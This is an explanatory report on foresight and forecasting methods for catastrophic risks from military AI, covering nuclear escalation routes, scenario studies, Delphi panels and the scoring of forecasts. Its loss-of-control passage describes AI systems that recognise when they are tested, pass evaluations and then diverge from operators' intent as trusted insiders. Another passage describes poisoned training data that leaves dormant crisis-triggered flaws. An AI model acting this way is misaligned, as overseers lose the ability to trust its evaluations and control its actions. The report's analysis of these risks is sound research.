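# Foresight Methods for Catastrophic Long-Horizon Risks from Military Artificial Intelligence

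## How military AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and why that is hard to foresee

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from weapons to intelligence analysis, planning and logistics. Most of the harm it can do is local, such as a strike on the wrong building or a supply plan that fails. A few possible harms are catastrophic, meaning on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. They are unlikely in any given year, and none has happened yet. Defence organisations and outside analysts try to anticipate them through foresight, which is organised work to identify possible futures and prepare for them, with or without estimating their probabilities. Much of this work has a long horizon of roughly ten years or more, beyond normal budget and planning cycles.

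### What armed forces do with AI

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, defines AI broadly as systems that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning and decision-making. By that definition, the US military used AI to plan logistics in the Gulf War of 1991. Militaries have since begun using AI more directly in combat. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to find targets. Ukraine has combined commercial satellite imagery with classified intelligence to locate Russian troops. In China, university researchers have generated military simulations with a language model, an AI system that is trained on text, answers questions and can act as a player or adviser. Many of these tools are decision-support systems, software that gives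 commanders or analysts assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

The best-documented expansion of military AI is in the United States. The AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January 2026, launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects" at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. One project develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the strike itself. Hegseth also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment here means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do.

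Use has grown accordingly. In early 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, and about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure. The two counts are inconsistent, but both exceed half the workforce. Officials plan to put the same class of models on secret and top-secret networks.

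GenAI.mil began with office work, while targeting runs through a different platform, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley runs the programme he was describing, and he gave no error rate. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), from the trade site Military AI, reports that his office has since been renamed but keeps the same mission.

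### Routes to catastrophe

How could any of this end in a catastrophe? Mainly through nuclear weapons, argued Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. Their threshold is at least one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years. They describe six scenarios:

- AI takes part in nuclear launch decisions.
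- AI speeds up a conflict and leaves the humans who decide with less time.
- AI fails in systems at the edge of the nuclear forces, such as the power grid.
- AI corrupts the information that leaders rely on.
- An attacker uses AI to break into nuclear command networks.
- Wider military use of AI unsettles the balance between nuclear powers.

Each scenario can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Some escalation is intentional, as when a state sees an advantage and takes it. Maas and colleagues divide the rest into three types. In inadvertent escalation, a leader acts on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into war. In accidental escalation, human and machine failures combine to produce a launch that no properly informed leader chose. Work from 2026 describes the steps in more detail and covers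 more fully two dangers that the 2023 typology mentions only briefly: clashes between opposing autonomous systems and loss of control of advanced AI.

Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe by producing false intelligence. A decision-support system that merges satellite images, intercepts and social-media posts could report a threat that does not exist because the data are poor, the situation resembles nothing in its training data, or an adversary has planted misleading inputs. The analyst cannot trace how the system reached its result and, under time pressure, tends to accept it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the ways such systems go wrong even when the software is sound. Leaders then raise the alert level. The other side's sensors detect the alert, its own software may classify it as preparation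 for an attack, and its reaction then seems to confirm the original false report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, treats this two-sided misreading as central. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which analysts dismiss a real warning because it conflicts with the model's output. A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is a related example.

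Speed can also do damage, even when the information is correct. Once detection and analysis take seconds, commanders come under pressure to respond just as quickly. They consult fewer people, skip cross-checks and push decisions down the chain of command. Each side also fears that the other will move first, so pausing to verify begins to look dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists considers this the most structurally significant way that current AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Maas and colleagues note that the AI need not even be in service, since believing that an opponent has it creates the same pressure. However, faster analysis could also leave leaders more time to think, because a missile's flight time does not depend on anyone's software. Whether that would help depends on whether leaders used the time to think and on the quality of the advice they got. Advice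 from AI could be a problem here, since language models leaned towards escalation in experiments that simulated nuclear crises.

Opposing autonomous systems could also trigger a clash that neither side intended. In one scenario, both sides jam satellite navigation and feed false signatures to each other's sensors. Operators who lose contact with their machines hand more control to automatic functions, and the machines then face conditions in which nobody has tested them. One machine fires or manoeuvres in a way its owner did not intend, the other side's machine responds, and commanders learn of the exchange only after it has begun. The Federation of American Scientists finds the cycle of jamming and adaptation in Ukraine; the later steps are conjecture. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns of escalation spirals that humans start and cannot control, but people would still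 have to make many decisions before a border clash between drones became a nuclear war.

Nuclear command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, advise leaders and carry or withhold orders to use nuclear weapons. The popular fear is that it will be fully automated. The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial precedent. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Yet Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launch today, and some analysts doubt that enough reliable imagery of nuclear targets exists to train a system for the task. Maas and colleagues worry more about AI in surrounding systems, such as the electricity grid, the computers that supply intelligence or the vehicles that carry warheads, where nobody reviews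 it as a nuclear system. An intruder might also use AI tools to break into a conventional military network that carries nuclear orders. The defender could not quickly establish who did it or why, and might conclude that someone was trying to disable its ability to retaliate.

Military AI could erode nuclear deterrence without malfunctioning. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and missile submarines provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. If cheap autonomous naval drones could track these submarines, the state that owns the drones might come to think a disarming strike could work, and the state that owns the submarines might feel that it had to use its weapons early or lose them. Even drones sent only to monitor submarines could look like scouts for an attack. Testing would not reveal this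 danger, because every system would be working as intended.

Loss of control is the most disputed route. Developers train an AI system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as the approval of human graders. The system learns to satisfy the stand-in, and perhaps also to recognise when it is being tested, so it passes its evaluations. An armed force then gives it credentials, tools and access to sensitive networks. If the system departs from its operators' intent, it does so from a trusted position, which the Federation of American Scientists compares to an insider threat. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that researchers have observed the component failures in experiments with leading models. Experts disagree about whether these failures would add up to a system that pursues its own ends against its operators. Such a system would be the extreme form of the imperfect alignment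 that Hegseth chose to tolerate.

### The sceptical view

Most military AI will never contribute to a global catastrophe. Much of it is used for logistics, maintenance and training, and according to the Belfer Center paper, military AI should also bring benefits in war, including fewer misidentified targets. Even a targeting error that kills many civilians can fall far below the threshold of a global catastrophe.

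Autonomous weapons attract the most public alarm, but Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms of killer drones were unlikely, on their own, to cause more than one million deaths in the near term. Supply looked like a bigger obstacle than cost. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that drones at $100 each could kill 100,000 people for $40 million, less than the price of one Minuteman III missile with its three warheads. But a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases at about 2,000 attack drones over a decade, and killing a million people would take two million drones at Aguirre's success rate of one in two. The supply argument is now weaker. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the war in Ukraine now involves the production of millions of drones a year, many for under $1,000. Someone would still have to deliver the swarm, though, and a state that wanted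 to kill on that scale already has better means.

A more general sceptical argument is that nuclear war was possible long before AI, so what matters is how much AI changes the risk. None of the causal chains provides an estimate of that change. They establish that AI could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely it is to do so.

### Why foresight is hard here

The most obvious obstacle to foresight is that no nuclear power has gone through a nuclear crisis with modern AI in its decision chain and left a record that others can study. Analysts instead rely on simulations, deliberate attempts to break systems, and comparisons with related fields. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each method has limits. For example, a simulation may leave out how an adversary adapts.

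Secrecy hides much of what evidence there is. States exaggerate some capabilities to deter and conceal others to keep an advantage, and outsiders can hardly verify a promise to keep a human in control. Garcia adds that this opacity encourages worst-case assumptions, so secrecy raises the risk as well as making it harder to measure.

The pace of change also makes foresight hard. In 2023, Maas and colleagues reasonably expected, given the evidence, that military AI would look relatively mundane for at least the next few years. Epic Fury came three years later. If the Pentagon does field new models within 30 days of release, a year-long study of any one model will describe something the force has already replaced.

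Adversaries make a military AI system's past performance a poor guide to its future reliability. An opponent can corrupt the system's training data, creating a flaw that stays dormant until a crisis triggers it. The system could therefore work reliably for a decade in peacetime and still fail in a crisis.

The worst outcomes require several things to go wrong together. Safety researchers have long argued that in complex, tightly linked systems, small faults combine in ways that no one anticipated, and that an extra safeguard can make matters worse by adding complexity. But reviewers look at one system at a time. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe, not decision-support systems. Interactions between rival states' systems are even harder to foresee, because each state keeps its systems secret and nobody can test them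 against each other.

### Why small annual probabilities matter

An event with a 1% chance of happening in a given year is easy to put off until next year. Over a long horizon it is not small. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An annual probability of 1% gives a cumulative probability of about 10% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative probabilities are about 1% and 5%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk from military AI.

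The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others, and neither is quite true. Risk rises in a crisis and falls when governments fix a problem. If it began at 1% a year and halved after each decade, the fifty-year total would be about 18% instead of 39%. Uncertainty about the true rate also changes the total. Someone who thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely has an average estimate of 1% a year, but should put the fifty-year risk at about 33%. This is because the years are no longer independent, since a long period without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower rate.

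A record without the event is weak evidence, however. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, there would be a 45% chance of going eighty years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%. The eighty-year record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate, although the two rates imply very different futures.

### Exploring and forecasting

Analysts respond to this in two ways. Some explore what could happen and by what steps, and look for measures that would help in several different futures. The Federation of American Scientists does this by considering three views of AI, without assigning them probabilities: that it is largely hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it is on the way to autonomous systems beyond human control. Others forecast, which means stating the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date,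 for example that a nuclear weapon will explode in war before 2036. With enough forecasts and outcomes, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Probability estimates for rare, long-range events are hard to check because the outcomes arrive slowly or never. Exploratory scenarios have a different limitation. An official can use the submarine-tracking story to see which step to interrupt, but not to decide whether to spend money on that step or on another.

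## Horizon scanning and scenario studies

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that could matter later. In scenario studies, analysts take a few of those changes and work out what the world might look like if they grew. Neither method needs probabilities, so analysts can begin before anyone has data. The use of language models to draft intelligence reports can illustrate both methods.

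### From weak signals to a watch list

Suppose a defence ministry sets up a team to scan for changes in intelligence work. The team first collects budgets, tenders, patents, technical papers and trade news, and talks to people who do the work. It notes the US plan to put commercial language models on secret and top-secret networks. An analyst tells the team that a model now writes the first draft of her daily summary. Scanners call items like these weak signals, because they are early and ambiguous and may come to nothing.

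The team then filters the items by asking whether each one is new, whether its source is credible and whether the change could plausibly affect the ministry. Catastrophic risks are easily discarded at this stage because an event without precedent tends to look implausible. If the team keeps the rejected items and notes why it rejected them, it can reconsider them later.

Next the team groups the remaining items. The two about model-drafted reports might go with a third, that propagandists are publishing text for AI systems to pick up, and a fourth, that new analysts get less practice reading raw sources. Together the four suggest that fewer people may be checking the evidence as it passes from the first intercept to the leader who acts on it, a possibility that none of them shows alone.

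Teams usually rank the clusters by scoring them for impact and uncertainty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), for example, charts 22 trends by their impact on global security and by how unsure the ministry's analysts and outside contacts were about them. The ministry describes the scores as subjective. High uncertainty means that people do not know how a trend will turn out, which is different from a low probability.

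Finally, the team monitors the top-ranked clusters. Someone has to be responsible for each one and review it on a set date, or nobody will read the scan's results.

### Building and using scenarios

A scenario team starts by choosing drivers, the forces that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. For intelligence reports drafted by AI models, one driver might be how well the models resist deliberate deception, and another might be relations between nuclear rivals. If each can turn out well or badly, there are four possible scenarios. Each added driver doubles the number, so five would give 32. Most teams stop at two, so their scenarios leave out every other driver.

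The team then writes each world out as a story. In the worst of the four, set in 2036, three allied intelligence agencies have bought the same language model. A third country plants forged shipping notices and social-media posts online. All three agencies report that a rival is dispersing its mobile missiles, and leaders take the three matching reports as confirmation. If the agencies worked independently and each had a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance of all three making it would be 1 in 8,000. With a shared model it could be close to 5%. The team notices the danger of a shared supplier, which was not in the original signal, only when someone has to explain how the mistake got past three agencies.

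The UK Ministry of Defence warned in *Global Strategic Trends* that cyberattacks and biased algorithms could undermine trust in intelligence even as AI made analysis more widely available. Rawsthorne, the ministry's head of strategic foresight, has written that new information tools could speed up decisions but bring risks of fragmentation, loss of control and unverified information.

After building the worlds, the team tests each policy in all of them. It can compare the results by regret, which is the harm a policy causes in a given world minus the harm the best policy for that world would have caused. The table below scores harm from 0 to 10, with regret in brackets. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

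| World | Ban model drafts | Allow them freely | Allow them, but a person checks the raw sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models hard to deceive, rivals calm | 3 (2) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Models hard to deceive, rivals hostile | 6 (4) | 2 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Models easy to deceive, rivals calm | 1 (0) | 4 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Models easy to deceive, rivals hostile | 2 (0) | 10 (8) | 4 (2) |
| Largest regret | 4 | 8 | 2 |

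Source checks are close to the best policy in all four worlds, though never the best, so a cautious ministry might choose them. This comparison requires no probabilities, but it does depend on the scores. If crisis pressure made the checks so hasty that harm in the last world scored 7 instead of 4, their largest regret would rise to 5 and a ban would look safer.

In the RAND Europe study *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) recommended this family of methods for military AI. They argued that multiplying probability by impact makes sense only when analysts have high confidence in both. Where confidence is low, they preferred strategies that minimise regret across the widest plausible range of futures, with detailed risk models to follow as evidence improves.

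The last product is a list of indicators, observable events that would suggest the world is moving towards one scenario and away from the others. For the 2036 story, the list might read:

- More than half of the intelligence reports that reach ministers begin as model drafts.
- Two allied agencies buy the same model for warning of attack.
- Later checks overturn a growing share of model-drafted reports, or nobody runs such checks.
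- A rival adopts similar software in its own warning system.
- A government raises its alert level because of a report that it later withdraws.

Good indicators are specific enough for two people to agree on whether they have occurred. The UK Ministry of Defence attaches watchpoints to its scenarios, but some are vague. For example, "There is an increase in the weaponisation of space" sets no threshold for the increase.

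### The Delphi method

Scanning and scenario teams both need expert judgement, and experts in a room influence each other. This is a problem in armed forces, where a major may not want to contradict a general. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to remove that pressure. A facilitator sends the same questions to each expert separately, then circulates the range of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and asks everyone to reconsider. The rounds continue until the answers change little.

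In an early experiment, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to take the view of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360.

Nobody could check whether the true figure lay in that range. Convergence may mean that people learned from each other's reasons, or only that those at the extremes got tired of defending their answers. Where researchers have been able to check the answers, the method has done fairly well. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual judgements in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. But most of those studies used questions with known or soon-known answers, such as almanac facts and short-term forecasts,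 which are very different from questions about an unprecedented war in 2045. For such risks, a Delphi exercise is more useful for the reasons it collects than for its estimates, including the reasons of people who refuse to change their answers.

### What the main studies found

The RAND Europe study is the most direct attempt to sort the strategic risks of military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office commissioned it in March 2024 and gave the team one month. According to RAND, the team drew on about 200 of 1,500 longlisted publications, seven outside workshops or webinars, and two parliamentary inquiries. It also interviewed 54 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks.

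Black and colleagues picked ten priority issues and assessed each by the worst it could do: put a country at a disadvantage in competition short of war, put it at a disadvantage in a conventional war, or bring about "catastrophe or existential threat". They gave no likelihoods, because deep uncertainty about AI's effects was one of their main findings. These concerns came top:

- AI-made disinformation, such as deepfakes, which could distort military decisions in a crisis.
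- New weapons in the hands of non-state groups, with bioweapons as the worst case.
- The linked effects of AI on the balance between attack and defence, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks.

Catastrophe therefore features prominently in the study. The ranking shows what informed people feared most in 2024. The interviewees had presumably read much of the same literature, so the ranking reflects fashion more than the number of sources suggests. Black and colleagues complained that public debate dwells on killer robots and artificial general intelligence at the expense of slower, indirect effects. They still included general intelligence in their list, although they called the subject contentious.

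*Global Strategic Trends*, published the same year, is a far larger study. It is the seventh edition the UK Ministry of Defence has produced since 2003, and it looks ahead to 2055. The project team consulted more than 10,000 people, worked with 47 academic institutions and wrote over 60 research papers. They also used an AI-based literature review and tested language models, always cross-checking the results. The report includes a grid of four future worlds based on two drivers: whether power stays with states or spreads to other actors, and whether those actors cooperate or compete. Five longer scenarios describe paths from the present to different world orders.

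Little of the report concerns military AI. Only four of its roughly 450 pages are on artificial intelligence, and they deal almost entirely with civilian matters such as health care, film and jobs. The chapter on conflict has scattered sentences on AI and extreme harm. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests there that AI could help a cyberattack to cause damage "of existential proportions", and says that AI-assisted manipulation of information could make crises harder to manage. None of the five scenarios mentions AI, not even the one in which rivalry ends in a devastating regional war and the ministry asks whether nuclear weapons will still deter. In the 2018 edition, by contrast, the ministry put "Harnessing artificial intelligence" first in its list of 16 focus areas.

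The flagship report also has to cover climate, population, trade and the polar regions, so it cannot treat every subject in depth. But a planner who read only that report would hardly learn that AI might affect nuclear escalation, even though the same ministry had commissioned the RAND study months earlier. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) starts from catastrophe instead of general trends, and it lists the military use of AI alongside climate change, biodiversity loss and weapons of mass destruction.

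Canada's exercise was shorter and more focused. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on five possible AI futures to 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the discussion. The workshop was about next-generation AI, so military use was only part of the agenda. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, the exercise's conclusion was that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The British report also used scenarios but would lead an official to a very different timetable, because it put AI that develops itself in "the longer term" and called it only "not an implausible development".

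The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) addresses the nuclear danger most directly. It records a day-long workshop on AI in nuclear command and control, where more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and people from civil society worked in groups through four hypothetical worlds. Because the organisers chose in advance to focus entirely on the route to catastrophe, the workshop cannot show that this risk deserves more attention than others.

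NATO publishes two foresight series, *Strategic Foresight Analysis* and *Science & Technology Trends*. The first covers broad political, social and environmental change, and its 2023 edition looks about twenty years ahead. The second, from the alliance's research organisation, covers technologies that could change warfare. Its 2023–2043 edition treats AI as one of ten emerging and disruptive technologies, and its 2025–2045 edition lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology among six large trends. Both series are organised around trends and technologies, and neither has a separate category for catastrophe from military AI. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment long did comparable work on future military competition, much of it secret.

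### Science fiction for the armed forces

In 2019 France's defence innovation agency announced the Red Team Défense, a group of about ten science-fiction writers, artists and other outsiders who would imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Paris Sciences et Lettres University ran the project with the defence ministry, and military and scientific advisers checked the ideas for plausibility. The published stories include a pirate nation of people displaced by rising seas, and a society whose members live in separate digital realities and can no longer agree on what is happening around them. The second scenario would make a crisis very hard to manage, and a panel of weapons specialists might well have missed it.

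The project's effects are harder to establish. The ministry kept some scenarios secret, saying they could give adversaries ideas. The public stories appeared as books and received a good deal of press attention. They show that the writers imagined unusual threats, but not whether any French planner bought, cancelled or rewrote anything as a result.

### How far to trust the results

Horizon scanning and scenario studies are good at getting people to consider a wider set of risks. For example, the shared-model failure in the 2036 story can be understood without special expertise, but somebody has to think of it first. The methods are much worse at ranking those risks, because a team can carefully score impact and uncertainty and still have no evidence that one unprecedented event is more likely than another.

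Stories also distort judgements of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

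If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 17%. Readers may overestimate that probability because each step seems likely. They may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an outcome because one chain leading to it is far-fetched, even though other chains could also produce it.

Few studies have checked whether scenarios improve decisions. One exception is a set of field experiments published in 2015 by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues. Transport planners judged long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. Using several scenarios did not make the planners more or less confident overall, but they tended to move towards more flexible options, which is probably desirable. However, the experiments did not track how the investments turned out, and the findings may not apply to decisions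 about nuclear forces.

Practitioners reply that accuracy is the wrong test. The UK Ministry of Defence assumes that predicting the future is impossible, and says it aims to reduce bias and surprise. In its 2024 report, the ministry notes that when the previous edition appeared in 2018, many people thought the world economy too interdependent for states to risk war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than four years later. A scenario that led planners to check whether they had enough ammunition for such a war would have been useful even if its author had thought the war unlikely.

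Claims that these studies are useful also need evidence. In *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK* (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence credited its foresight work with influencing its Arctic strategy, its space strategy and its approach to autonomous systems. Olive, in *Navigating a more dangerous and uncertain future*, describes the report's 2024 edition as an early milestone in the government's defence review and notes that other countries now take part in the programme. So people in government do read the reports. A ministry could test fairly cheaply whether the reports change their decisions by having planners write down their choices before seeing the scenarios and again after working through them.

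## Probability forecasts by experts and officials

A scenario study gives a ministry a list of dangers but little idea which is most likely. Forecasters try to estimate how likely each one is. They have a good record on some kinds of question, mostly political events a few months away. There is less evidence of their accuracy on rarer and more distant events, and the catastrophes that military AI might cause are rare and may be decades away.

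### Eliciting and pooling forecasts

Forecasting begins with a well-worded question, which defines an event, a date and the source that will settle the answer, such as two particular news agencies. "Will AI cause a nuclear crisis?" is no use because two honest people could disagree afterwards about whether it had.

Even a carefully worded forecasting question can exclude a relevant event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

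Forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar events have happened, and then adjust for what is different this time. A nuclear war that AI helps to start has no base rate, so forecasters have to use one from other events, perhaps nuclear crises or false alarms in warning systems. Their choice can largely determine the probability they arrive at.

For rare events, the method used to combine the experts' answers can change the result several-fold. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their mean is 5.3%, three-quarters of which comes from the highest estimate. Their median is 1%. If the analyst converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean, the result is about 1.4%. A report could accurately give the panel's estimate as either 1% or 5%. Most published panels report medians, which are stable but don't show when one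 expert is very worried.

The US military's own procedure is coarser. *Rethinking Risk in Great Power Competition*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes planners judging a threat's likelihood by intuition and placing it in one of four bands. The lowest band runs from about 0 to 20%, so nearly every catastrophic risk would fall there. If the bands described annual chances, a risk at the top of the lowest band would have an 89% chance of occurring within ten years. A risk of 0.1% a year would have a 1% chance over the same period, yet the planner's chart would show both as equally likely. CSIS objects that turning a hunch into a percentage gives a false impression of statistical rigour, and that the method doesn't account for dissent or gaps in the evidence. It wants planners to revise their estimates as news arrives, with some changes triggering a review of the plan.

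In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and several colleagues found that rounding hundreds of thousands of tournament forecasts into a few verbal categories made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

### The Brier score and rare events

The usual measure of a forecast for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

(*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing.

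If the true chance is *q*, the average score will be

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

No forecaster can reduce *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects chance. The term (*p* − *q*)² depends on skill, and it is smallest when forecasters report what they believe and their beliefs are correct.

For rare events, Brier scores barely distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet her average penalty for the error is only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, per question. On the 99% of questions where nothing happens, she scores 0.000001 and a rival who correctly said 1% scores 0.0001, which is worse because lower scores are better. It would take about 2,000 independent questions before her expected deficit was twice its standard error. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about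 1,100, still more than anyone has for nuclear war.

A tournament can therefore identify people who are good at forecasting everyday geopolitics, but it provides almost no evidence about whether someone who says 1% is more accurate than someone who says 0.1%. That tenfold difference in estimated risk matters to a ministry deciding how much to spend on prevention.

### What the tournaments showed

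The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, held from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed on several hundred questions about world events, most of which had answers within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Its organisers put roughly the top 2% of their volunteers into teams and called them superforecasters. Most superforecasters stayed well above average in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

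Friedman (2025) reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a one-hour online course improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy, but they were still moderately overconfident. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time.

The project's best method of pooling forecasts did about 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Accounts of the project often describe this as superforecasters beating analysts who had access to secrets, but some of the margin probably came from the pooling.

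Experts did less well in Tetlock's earlier research. According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they had an average of twelve years' experience but barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same chance. They did far better than undergraduates.

### How well officials judge probabilities

Friedman tested officials directly because tournament volunteers are not the people who advise ministers. He worked with four military colleges where officers on their way to senior command study alongside civilian officials. Three are in Canada, Norway and the United States, and NATO runs the fourth. In most classes, more than 90% of the students took part, and 1,894 people from more than forty countries made 63,130 judgements. Each person read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and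 estimated the chance that each was true.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

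Friedman also found that people tend to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposes. He asked half of one group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions the total averaged 110%. An official asked only "Is the rival preparing a strike?" will presumably lean towards yes. It would be better to ask how likely each of several explanations is, including an exercise or a sensor fault.

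A random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. Nobody has tested whether the improvement lasts.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, given without staff work. The officials who made actual forecasts were, if anything, more overconfident. But when David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, they found that the analysts were underconfident. Review by colleagues and the fear of an embarrassing mistake may explain the difference.

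Applying Friedman's correction to catastrophes would also be a mistake. He advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than 10%. That is sensible for questions like his, where true and false statements were both common, but it would be absurd for a nuclear war next year. His results are a good reason to distrust an official who calls a warning system certain to work, but they do not help much in choosing between probabilities of 1% and 0.1%.

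### Forecasts decades ahead

Defence planners need forecasts that reach much further ahead than those made in tournaments, because a major weapon can take twenty years to develop. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a formal think-tank study, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber operations and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

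Those numbers would encourage anyone who has to foresee military AI, which is an information technology. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeated them for a NATO audience and concluded that such forecasts can inform research spending. But the test was generous in several ways:

- A prediction passed if any country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale or tried one out in the field.
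- Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions, along with everything on nuclear, chemical and biological warfare.
- They turned "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", so they were not checking probabilities.
- They did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

The last omission matters most for catastrophic risk, because a forecaster could score 100% on Kott and Perconti's test and still miss an invention that upsets nuclear deterrence. They call this omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

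Other studies give very different figures. Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did, probably because the trends in cost and performance were already visible. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded, but they used a stricter test that required the event to occur close to the predicted year. They also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave more accurate dates. Dates matter a great deal for military AI because a safeguard that arrives five years after the weapon offers little protection.

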